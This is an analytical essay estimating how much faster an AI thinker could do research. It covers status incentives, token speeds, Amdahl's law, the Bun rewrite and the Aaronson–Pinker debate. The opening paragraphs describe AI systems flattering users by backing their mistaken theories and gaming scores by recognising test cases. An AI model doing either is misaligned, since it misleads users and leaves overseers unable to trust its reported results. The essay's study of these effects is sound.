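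If people give higher ratings to answers they agree with, a system may learn to flatter users by supporting their mistaken theories. A system can also game its score by getting high marks without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. In both cases the work shifts towards whatever the evaluator rewards, much as a scientist's work may shift towards whatever a prestigious journal will accept. This can happen without the system feeling pride or wanting admiration, and the estimate needs to count only the effect on useful work.

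The comparison is closest when a scientist also seeks approval at the expense of truth. Otherwise, the two kinds of distortion can do quite different damage. A rushed protein structure is less precise than it could have been but usually still contains real information, while a program that only recognises its tests may be worthless. Scientists also expect rivals to examine their work for years, and fear of exposure gives them some reason to be careful. Training that scores a system at the end of each task provides no such reason unless the developers build in later checks.

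Suppose that one in ten of a system's finished pieces of work is worthless, and that finding the bad ones adds 10 percent to the time spent on every piece. Useful output per hour is then 0.9 divided by 1.1, or about 0.82 of what it would be if all the work were sound and none needed checking. If nobody checks, the time is saved but the errors remain, and later work may depend on them. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that a system with no interest in prestige could still have an *m* below 1, and that moderate rates of gaming could cancel any saving from the absence of races.

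The distortion also depends on the task, so we should expect *m* to vary between jobs even for the same AI system. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, which leaves little room for false success if the system is proving the right statement. A recommendation about which research project to fund has no such test, and a system could flatter the person asking without anyone noticing for years.

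### A defensible range

These studies observed people who had less to gain from a race, people who faced a less intimidating field, and people who had already won the highest prize. None observed a mind without status motives, so any value of *m* requires some judgement.

If status wastes 15 percent of all effort and a thinker indifferent to status escapes half of that waste, the useful share of its time rises from 85 to 92.5 percent, which makes *m* about 1.1. If status wastes 43 percent, an upper estimate based on the cost of repeated work in structural biology, the useful share rises from 57 to 78.5 percent, and *m* is about 1.4. The assumption that the thinker escapes half is a guess, based on how much of the waste other people would still cause. The higher figure is generous for most work, because structural biology has unusually strong races and because the estimate treats wasted money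 as wasted time.

For the lower end, suppose the thinker recovers none of the waste and loses a fifth of its useful output through weaker effort, poorer choice of questions or gamed results, which gives a factor of 0.8. The Fields Medal study makes such a loss plausible but does not establish its size. The experience of the structural-genomics groups suggests that a clear mission can prevent much of it. A thinker with no reason to work could do far worse than 0.8, but the claim is about one that works steadily at its task.

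A range of 0.8 to 1.4, with 1.1 as a working value, seems reasonable for one thinker among people who still care about status. For pure mathematics at very high speed, a value close to 1 is easier to defend, since racing would waste little of the thinker's time. The thinking gain *k* changes by a factor of less than two over the whole range, and would lie between about 350 and 620 for a thinker that never stopped and ran at 100 times human speed. Indifference to status is therefore a small part of the case for superhuman achievement, unless it leads the thinker to much better questions.

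That possibility is the hardest to measure, because it may take decades to learn whether a neglected question was worth pursuing. The smaller effects are easier to test. Researchers could record how much of a scientist's week goes into races, duplicated projects and disputes over credit, especially in fields that need no laboratory. They could also experiment directly on AI systems by giving copies of one system the same research tasks, rewarding some copies for their place on a public ranking and others for results that survive a later, hidden check. Comparing the number of sound results per hour in each group would show how much the choice of reward matters. A third group, trained without either reward, would be closer to a thinker indifferent to status than any human volunteer could be.

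## Measuring how much faster a mind or machine thinks

The hours factor cannot exceed 4.4 and the motive factor is probably close to 1, so a thinking gain in the hundreds needs a large speed factor, *s*. But people measure speed in different ways, and "ten times faster" can describe at least three things:

- Step speed compares how long one elementary step of thought takes, such as producing the next word.
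- Task speed compares how long it takes to finish a piece of work to the same standard, such as a proof or a working program.
- Project speed compares the calendar time from the start of a project to its end, with all its nights, delays and helpers.

The speed factor is the task speed of one thinker, during working hours, on tasks that consist only of thinking. An emulation's task speed equals its step speed, because it goes through the same steps as the brain it copies. An AI system may need many more steps than a person for the same task, or fewer, so its step speed can easily differ from its task speed by a factor of ten.

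### The pace of human thought

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people process about 10 bits of information a second in almost any activity. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The paper's main example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister explained in an interview with The Transmitter that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and that it takes about ten yes-or-no questions to pick out one of them.

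Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply if they have to copy random letters. Their fingers do not seem to be the main limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so learning which one is on the table takes 65 bits. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, with almost no hand movement. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities:

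| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Following a spoken presentation in English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The estimates vary tenfold, which matters a great deal for telling a speed factor of 10 from one of 100. For speech alone, the estimate is 13 or 39 bits a second, depending on the study. The variation matters little for Zheng and Meister's question of why the senses take in about a hundred million times more information than people use.

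Critics have mostly objected to what the estimate leaves out. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but adds that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and are recorded ten times a second. That assumes every posture is equally likely and unrelated to the one a tenth of a second earlier. Neither is true of real movement, so the actual figure must be lower, though it could still be far above 10.

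A bigger problem for our purpose is that the rate leaves out the thinking behind a choice. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. Hitting a key harder does not raise it, because the text stays the same. Suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves and picks one after three minutes. The choice carries 5 bits, so the player's rate is about 0.03 bits a second. The typist's rate is 360 times higher, but that does not mean the typist thinks 360 times faster.

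So we can't find *s* by dividing a machine's output in bits by 10. Zheng and Meister expect machines with cognition at "kilobits/s", at least a hundred times the human rate, which is also a claim about steps. Their survey does support a rough pace for a single line of conscious thought. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the work, described the limit to Scientific American as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation". Zheng and Meister also argue that people follow only one such line at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

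Speech is therefore a reasonable measure of one thinker's step speed. At 150 words a minute, and about four tokens for every three English words, speech runs at 3.3 tokens a second.

### What it costs to produce words faster

A language model also produces its answer one token at a time. The cost of generating tokens faster depends on the work the hardware does for each one. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works this out in detail. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, from memory. They must also do about two arithmetic operations per weight for every user they are serving. The chips can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the time per token.

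A small model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each can run on one Nvidia H100 chip. The chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes just under 5 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 200 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one user takes only 16 microseconds, so the chip can do it for about 300 users in the time it takes to read the weights once. Operators therefore process requests in batches. If the chip costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $2.70 when one user has the chip alone and about one cent when 300 users share it. Real costs are higher because no chip runs at its theoretical best.

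In this simple case, a user who pays for the whole chip gets no extra speed, because the chip still has to read all the weights. To go faster, the operator has to divide the weights among several chips so that each reads only a part. The chips then have to combine their results about four times in each layer of the model. In Erdil's simplified calculation, doubling the number of chips halves the reading time, but the delay from combining results grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. Beyond a certain point, adding chips makes the model slower.

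To combine their results, the chips must also send each other data, and the amount grows with the number of users in the batch. A fast service therefore needs smaller batches as well as more chips, so fewer users share a higher cost. Long documents add to the cost because the chips must also read stored data about each user's text. The model Mistral Large 2 has 244 gigabytes of weights, and each user with 100,000 tokens of text adds 36 gigabytes of reading for every new token. With more than about seven such users in a batch, reading their stored data takes longer than reading the weights.

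Erdil estimated the speed a provider would choose, given how much customers seem to value speed, and the highest speed possible at any price:

| Model | Likely commercial speed (tokens per second) | Highest speed (tokens per second) | Highest speed as a multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 189 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 122 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | 106 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 215 | 65 |

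These models and the H100 chip are several generations old, so the figures are not limits on what companies can do now. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by only about 25 percent at a fixed cost per token. Chips that the company Groq designed for fast generation were two to three times faster than the best Nvidia-based services in his comparison. Paying any amount more for the same chips and model at most doubles the speed, and this result is more likely to last than the specific figures.

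Larger models are also slower. Among models that use all their weights for every token, speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model 100 times larger runs at about a tenth of the speed. Combining a small model's speed with a large model's ability therefore overstates how fast a model of that ability runs.

Speculative decoding avoids part of the wait. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those it might have produced itself. The answers are guaranteed to follow the same distribution as if the large model had worked alone. Erdil calculates that this would raise Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at similar cost. The gain depends on how often the small model guesses well, typically 70 to 90 percent of the time. With drafts of five tokens, his formula gives an average of 2.8 tokens per pass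 at 70 percent and 4.1 at 90 percent. The same model should therefore run faster on routine passages than on surprising ones.

As of November 2026, Anthropic sells a fast mode that runs some of its Claude models up to 2.5 times faster without changing their quality. Fast mode costs $80 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, $40 for Claude Opus 5.5, and $50 for the older Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) reports a standard price of $25 for Opus 5, half the fast price. Anthropic charged a larger premium when it introduced fast mode with Opus 4.6, up to six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold gain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

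The price of the same 2.5-times speedup thus fell from six times the normal price to twice the normal price. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long tasks that the model does on its own, where the company thinks a quick response matters less. These tasks most resemble the work of our fast thinker. The thinker's speed in practice may depend as much on what people will pay as on what the hardware allows.

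### From tokens to finished tasks

A model that produces 100 tokens a second is 30 times faster than speech. Suppose a person needs an hour to solve a problem. An hour of speech is about 12,000 tokens, and the comparison works whether or not the person thinks in words. If the model needs 12,000 tokens to solve the same problem, it finishes in two minutes, 30 times faster than the person. If it needs 120,000, it takes 20 minutes and is only three times faster.

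The speed factor *s* is the model's tokens per second divided by 3.3, then by the number of tokens it uses for each token of human thought. A model that uses one token for each token of human thought needs 33 tokens a second to reach a speed factor of 10, and 333 to reach 100. A model that uses ten needs 333 and 3,333. The fastest entry in Erdil's table, at 215 tokens a second, would give a speed factor of 65 for the first model and 6.5 for the second.

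The number of tokens needed varies with the task. A programmer may type, delete and retype a routine function that a model writes correctly in one go, so the model could need fewer tokens than the person. On a hard problem, the model may write many pages of reasoning to find something an expert would notice at once. A model can also read faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of a document in parallel. Its advantage on a task that mostly involves reading a long contract could therefore be much larger than its writing speed suggests.

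Claude users can change both parts of the calculation. Fast mode reduces the time per token, and a lower effort setting reduces the number of tokens by making the model think less before it answers. If fast mode makes each token 2.5 times faster and lower effort halves the number of tokens, the answer arrives in a fifth of the time. But only the factor of 2.5 clearly counts towards *s*, because the argument holds skill fixed and a model that thinks less may do worse work.

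Failed attempts also take time. If half of a model's attempts at a task fail and it has to start again after each failure, it needs two attempts on average, so the model that was three times faster is only 1.5 times faster. A fair test would give people and models the same tasks, accept only work that meets the same standard, and time everything up to the accepted answer. This would avoid guessing how many tokens correspond to a human thought.

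### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Speedups on whole projects can be much larger. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript software, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to rewrite the 535,496 lines of Zig code. He did it in 11 days with Claude. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so neither the estimate nor the account is independent.

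The 33-fold difference between a year and 11 days does not measure how much faster Claude thought than an engineer, because many agents worked at once and Sumner guided them. He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some agents wrote or repaired code, others looked for mistakes, and the agents then made corrections. He ran four groups of 16 agents at once while they translated the files. At least two agents reviewed each change. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, and for most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and adjusted the workflows when something went wrong.

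To see how much of the 33 came from speed, we have to guess some numbers. Suppose the small team would have been four engineers, each working 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 8,000 hours. Eleven days contain 264 hours. The speed of each agent then depends on how many were working on average:

| Average number of agents at work | Agent-hours in 11 days | Speed of each agent compared with an engineer |
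|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,056 | 7.6 times |
| 16 | 4,224 | 1.9 times |
| 64 | 16,896 | 0.5 times |

If the project averaged 16 agents, it had four times as many workers as the human team. Each agent could work 4.4 times as many hours a year as an engineer and was 1.9 times as fast. Multiplying the three gives 33. If 64 agents had worked throughout the same 11 days, each would have been slower than an engineer. The average was probably below 64, since Sumner's log has 695 saved changes in the busiest hour and only one in several others. A larger or smaller human team would change the last column in proportion.

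A single agent working at 1.9 times an engineer's speed would have needed 176 days for the port, and that is the figure to compare with one fast thinker. Sumner could divide the work because Bun consisted of 1,448 files that different agents could translate at the same time, and because existing tests could show whether the result behaved like the original. Even so, about two minutes after he set the agents to work on all the files, some were running commands that disrupted the others' changes, and he had to forbid those commands.

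Quoting the project's peak speed would be even more misleading. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, the million lines of new code that Anthropic reports would have taken about 13 hours, one-twentieth of the time the project took. Divided among 64 agents, the peak rate is only about 20 lines a minute each, which a typist copying 30-character lines at 120 words a minute would match.

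Writing the code was also only part of the job. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents took about two days to translate the files and another 12 hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors. Most of the remaining time went on making Bun's commands work, passing its tests and cleaning up the code. If Claude had produced tokens twice as fast, the translation might have taken one day, but the whole project would have been twice as fast only if all the later work had sped up as much.

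Sumner's trial run suggests a better way to measure the speed factor. Before starting on all 1,448 files, he tried the method on three. One agent wrote each new file, two reviewed it and one made corrections. An engineer could translate the same three files using the same guide and acceptance standard. Comparing the engineer's time with that of a single agent doing every stage would give a task speed for this kind of work.

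## Finding the work that takes as long as before

A timed comparison like that one measures how fast a system thinks. Most projects also include waits for test results, replies or deliveries, and these take as long as before. A whole project therefore speeds up by the full thinking gain, *k*, only if it has no waits.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a human professional needs calendar time *T* to finish a project. The thinking share of that time, *p*, includes the nights and weekends when work stops only because the person is resting. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, does not shrink when thinking gets faster.

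A thinker with a gain of *k* gets through the first part in *pT*/*k* and the second in (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing *T* by the sum of the two gives the gain for the whole project:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the steps a program must run one after another limit how much extra processors can speed it up.

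| Thinking share *p* | Gain at *k* = 10 | Gain at *k* = 100 | Gain at *k* = 438 | Limit as *k* grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 82 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 305 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 438 | none |

The column for 438 describes a thinker that runs at 100 times human speed and never stops. If half of a project is waiting, this thinker is barely ahead of one with a *k* of 10. The last column gives the upper limit, 1 / (1 − *p*), which holds however fast the thinker runs.

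Small waits greatly reduce the overall gain at high speeds. At a *k* of 100, the gain drops to 50 once waiting makes up 1/99 of the project, which is less than four days in a year. With a thinking share of 0.9, a thinker at this speed would do about nine years of work in a year, rather than the century people sometimes suggest.

A thinker with several projects could work on one while waiting on another. At *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 100, thinking takes up about 8 percent of the shortened project, so the thinker could keep about twelve going at once if the laboratories and colleagues could handle them all. Switching between projects would let it finish many more a year but wouldn't shorten any of them.

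### Listing the waits

To estimate *p*, we can go through the calendar of a finished project and mark the periods in which more thinking would not have moved it forward. The table shows this for an invented example, a chemist who spends 50 weeks developing a better coating for a battery electrode.

| Wait | Weeks | Why faster thinking does not shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 14 | Test batteries have to charge and discharge hundreds of times |
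| Computing runs | 3 | The simulations run on a separate computer at its usual speed |
| Other people | 4 | Colleagues read drafts and answer questions at human speed |
| Permission | 2 | The safety committee meets once a month |
| Shipping | 2 | A supplier has to make and deliver the materials |

The waits add up to 25 weeks, so *p* is 0.5. A thinker with a *k* of 100 does the other 25 weeks of work in a quarter of a week and finishes in 25.25 weeks. Doubling its speed would save another 21 hours, while halving the time for experiments would save seven weeks.

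When two waits happen at the same time, such as when the committee considers the application while the materials are in transit, only the longer one counts. A more serious error is to miss waits that a person sleeps through. Suppose a researcher starts a 14-hour computing run at six every evening and reads the result at eight the next morning. Their diary shows no waiting, which suggests a *p* of 1. A thinker at 100 times human speed does the day's eight hours of thinking in about five minutes and then has to wait 14 hours for the run. Each cycle takes just over 14 hours instead of 24, so the work goes about 1.7 times as fast. We therefore have to record how long every run and delivery takes, even if the person was asleep or busy with something else.

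### More thought for each result

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter argues that speeding up an agent is equivalent to slowing down its environment. If a laboratory produces one result a day, a thinker at 100 times human speed has 100 subjective days to consider each result before the next one arrives. Hutter expects its decisions to become better reasoned but less informed, because it makes fewer observations per hour of thought. He also suspects, with less confidence, that anyone can get only so much out of a small amount of information.

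Over a calendar month, the thinker receives as many results as a human rival and can analyse each far more thoroughly. It is worse informed only if it acts before the results arrive, for instance by settling ten features of a design while the first test is still running. If it waits for the results, it avoids this problem, but its project then moves only as fast as the laboratory can run the tests.

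Hutter also considers the reverse case, in which an agent's slow colleagues are sped up. The agent then gets more done, and from its point of view, this is the same as being slowed down itself. If the agent and its whole environment speed up equally, only the pace changes. In the chemist's project, colleagues who worked as fast as the thinker would turn four weeks of waiting into thinking time. The overall gain would rise only from 2.0 to about 2.3, because the batteries would still need 14 weeks.

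### How much good choices can save

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of waits, but a thinker that chose its experiments well might need to run fewer. Luuk (2026) estimated the possible saving in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, using simulated agents that differ only in how well they choose what to test.

Each simulated world contains 100 real hypotheses, which work like switches. Flipping a switch raises or lowers an overall score, and the size of the change depends on the positions of several other switches. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. It tests one at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. Luuk can also add useless hypotheses, which never change the score. A test takes the same time whichever agent runs it, and thinking takes no time.

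A number called β sets the quality of an agent's choices. With probability β, the agent picks the available hypothesis that would raise the score most, and otherwise it picks at random. The ordinary agent has a β of 0.1 and the superintelligent one a β of 0.9. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times and recorded the average time until an agent had made all the progress it could:

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
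|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| 70% known, three useless hypotheses per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| 10% known, nine useless per real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| The same, with delays for permission | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| 10% known, nine useless per real one, tests 100 times slower | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| The same, with delays for permission | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

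The second scenario differs from the first only in adding useless hypotheses. In the first, a random choice succeeds fairly often, so poor judgement slows the ordinary agent only a little. Once the useless hypotheses are added, the ordinary agent wastes most of its tests and takes more than four times as long, while the superintelligent agent avoids them and takes hardly any longer. The advantage grows from 1.8 to 7.5 almost entirely because the ordinary agent gets slower.

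Luuk also derives an upper limit on the ratio between the two agents' chances of success. If a share *r* of the available hypotheses would succeed, an agent picks a successful one with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. When half would succeed, the two agents' chances are 95 and 55 percent, a ratio of 1.7. When one in a hundred would succeed, the chances are 90.1 and 10.9 percent, a ratio of 8.3. The ratio cannot exceed 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine, however rare success becomes.

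Permission delays apply to ten hypotheses that many others depend on. In the world with quick tests, testing each of these takes 20 times as long as an ordinary test. The delays add about 56 units of time for the ordinary agent and 41 for the superintelligent one, which needed only 10.5 in total without them. So an agent that wastes almost no time still spends most of its schedule waiting for permission, much as Amdahl's law would predict.

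Speed does not explain these advantages, because thinking takes no time in the simulation and making an agent think faster would change nothing. The superintelligent agent has better judgement, which our thinker lacks. The results are relevant only if a human-level mind with 100 times as long to think would choose its tests much better, which Luuk did not examine. The simulation also assumes that no agent can shorten a test, so it is not evidence that real tests will always take as long as they do now.

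### Where the waits can shrink

A defender of the fast thinker can reply that *p* is not fixed, because someone who thinks this quickly can do more thinking to avoid waiting. In the battery project, the chemist's 25 weeks of thinking take the fast thinker a quarter of a week, so ten times as much thinking would take two and a half weeks. If the extra planning halved the time for experiments, the project would take 20.5 weeks instead of 25.25, and the overall gain would rise from 2.0 to 2.4.

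Simulation can replace an experiment when people understand the process well enough to calculate the result. Engineers can use it to reject many wing shapes before they build a physical model. Simulation helps much less when nobody knows the mechanism, as when researchers run a drug trial to look for rare side effects. Even a good theory may take years to confirm. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012.

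Reorganising the tests can save even more. Suppose the chemist's 14 weeks of experiments consist of four tests of three and a half weeks each, with two possible results per test that determine what to test next. The fast thinker has time to design all 15 tests that might be needed (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). It could then run them all at once and have its answer in three and a half weeks. The whole project would take less than 15 weeks, about 3.4 times as fast as before.

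This requires nearly four times as many tests, and a chain of ten such tests would require 1,023. This approach also works only if the thinker can foresee the possible results, so it suits searching among known options better than exploring something new. Luuk makes the related objection that running many experiments in parallel produces more results without making any single experiment faster.

A better instrument would make each experiment faster. Luuk replies that developing a new method and checking it before use also takes time. But he concedes that later tests could become much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. Suppose a new method takes ten weeks to check and then cuts each test from two weeks to one day. By the sixth test, it has saved more time than the checking took. A faster instrument is therefore most useful in a long programme of similar tests and may not be worth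 building for a single test.

The thinker has less control over how long it waits for other people. It can avoid some repeat reviews by writing clearer applications and anticipating questions. But a committee that meets once a month will keep to that schedule unless whoever runs it agrees to a change.

### When programmers speed up and reviewers do not

Software development shows what happens when one stage of work gets much faster. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the pull requests they completed. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

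Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Part of the rise may have had other causes, and He and colleagues' cautious estimate of AI's own effect is a factor of 1.46. They regard the results as an upper bound for the industry because the company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools and had many new projects.

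Human review did not keep up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

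Although the number of changes doubled, He and colleagues found that pull requests the company attributed to AI took about 22 percent longer than others from the first saved change to the end of review. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Work before submission took about 3 percent less time, but review took about 20 percent longer. Authors may have used AI for harder changes, so AI may not have caused all of the delay.

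The company's waiting times eventually improved because it sent fewer changes through careful review. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took at least about 66 hours, and this figure then fell as more changes bypassed human reviewers. Among changes that received a written human comment, the same figure rose from 63 hours before the rise in AI use to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

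This supports the reply that an organisation can change *p* by reorganising its work. But we can count it as a gain in speed only if the work stayed as good as before. The company accepted about the same share of changes as before and did not later reverse a larger share. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and give little information about how easy the code will be to maintain.

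Evidence from other organisations is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap. The gap may therefore reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat its code.

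### From lines of code to released software

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed the gain through to finished software. It used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, looking at activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which work under a developer's supervision; and autonomous agents, which take on a whole task.

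| Stage of production | Increase from autocomplete | Further increase from interactive agents | Increase from all tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do, such as combining changes, reviewing them and preparing releases. AI tools also tend to write longer code, which inflates the first row but does not explain why commits rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent.

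We can use Amdahl's law to estimate the thinking share from these figures. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, *p* is about 0.36, and even instant coding would make releases at most about 1.6 times as frequent. This gives only an order of magnitude, because it treats output per week as a measure of the time to finish a project. Releases also increased gradually after adoption, and some of the new code may have reached users after the study ended.

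Some of the increase in coding may not be an effect of AI, since people often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, made about 23 percent more commits in the long run. The increase after adopting AI agents was far larger, so the timing of adoption can explain only a small part of it.

Demirer and colleagues also fitted a formula for how a gain at one stage passes to the next. The formula depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human work. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula for each stage is the same as Amdahl's law. It fits the autocomplete data best at 0.25, which means extra code is even less useful without extra human work. With the fitted values, an unlimited supply of code at the first stage would raise releases by about 9 percent, compared with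 31 percent if Amdahl's law held at every stage.

That limit is probably too strict, because the formula keeps the human effort at later stages fixed, but a programmer who saves an hour of typing can spend it reviewing. Demirer and colleagues treat the fitted values as suggestive.

The slow stage also changes as tools improve. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while autonomous agents can prepare a whole pull request. Agents increased commits by 34 percent and pull requests by 72 percent, whereas the gain usually shrinks between those stages. An estimate of *p* from the autocomplete years would therefore be too low for a programmer using today's agents.

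Even after a program is released, people have to find it and start using it. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise with the number of apps, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps were worse or whether people had not found them yet.

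## Whether a faster mind would have better ideas

The surge in new apps also raises the question of whether a fast thinker would have better ideas or only more of them. We can't tell from the thinking gain, *k*, what a mind would do with a hundred years of thought after using up its best ideas.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued about this in 2022. Their exchange began with GPT-3, an early large language model, and whether larger models of the same kind would lead to general intelligence. Pinker thought "general intelligence" had no clear meaning. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a goal in some environment, which implies there are as many intelligences as goals and environments.

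Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admitted that he could not define superintelligence, but offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said while thinking a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, Aaronson expected it to discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. These times are roughly Einstein's own divided by 1,000. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and completed general relativity ten years later. At 1,000 times the speed, one year shrinks to under nine hours and ten years to less than four days. At 100 times, the ten years take about five weeks, and at 10 times they take a year.

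Aaronson chose speed to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible. If a computer can in principle simulate Einstein's brain, a faster computer can run the same simulation faster, and the remaining problems are engineering ones. He then added fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, along with thousands of copies. These additions make the example much more persuasive, but they bring collective superintelligence into an argument that began with one fast mind.

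### What Pinker disputed

Pinker replied that nobody was copying Einstein's brain and that AI systems did not think as Einstein had. That was true of the engineering in 2022, but it has no bearing on whether such a mind is possible. He also argued that particle accelerators and clinical trials would still determine the pace of discovery. Aaronson had already allowed for this. His simulated Einstein could ask human physicists to run experiments but would wait a very long subjective time for the results. Amdahl's law describes how much those waits limit the overall speedup, so the remaining disagreement is about the thinking itself.

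Pinker also denied that brilliance is a general power. He wrote that "Einstein was no Einstein" in many areas, citing quantum physics and Einstein's belief that only a world government could save humanity. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons unless it submitted to such a government, and a faster Russell would have offered the same plan much sooner. Mateus Araújo, a reader of Aaronson's blog, replied that relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. That seems right if the claim is about achievement in one field. But Pinker's examples show that speed won't improve a bad judgement that the thinker never reconsiders.

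Pinker and Aaronson returned to the subject a month later, and Aaronson published both sides in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine although no single advanced physiology could supply them all. Aaronson replied that whether we would recognise something is a separate question from whether it could exist. He then said he meant insight as far beyond von Neumann's as von Neumann's was beyond an average person's, and not just faster calculation. Speed alone would be enough for Aaronson's first example, a thousandfold Einstein, but not for this kind of insight, since Einstein could have had each of the faster mind's thoughts.

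### What speed buys in a blind search

Pinker also objected that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would make almost no difference to the time needed to find a true one.

Suppose a theory consists of *n* yes-or-no choices, and a thinker can learn nothing about any choice until it tests a complete theory. It then has 2<sup>*n*</sup> theories to test. A thinker that tests *k* times as many in the same period can search *k* × 2<sup>*n*</sup> theories, which equals 2 to the power of *n* + log<sub>2</sub> *k*. It can therefore search theories with log<sub>2</sub> *k* more choices, whatever the value of *n*.

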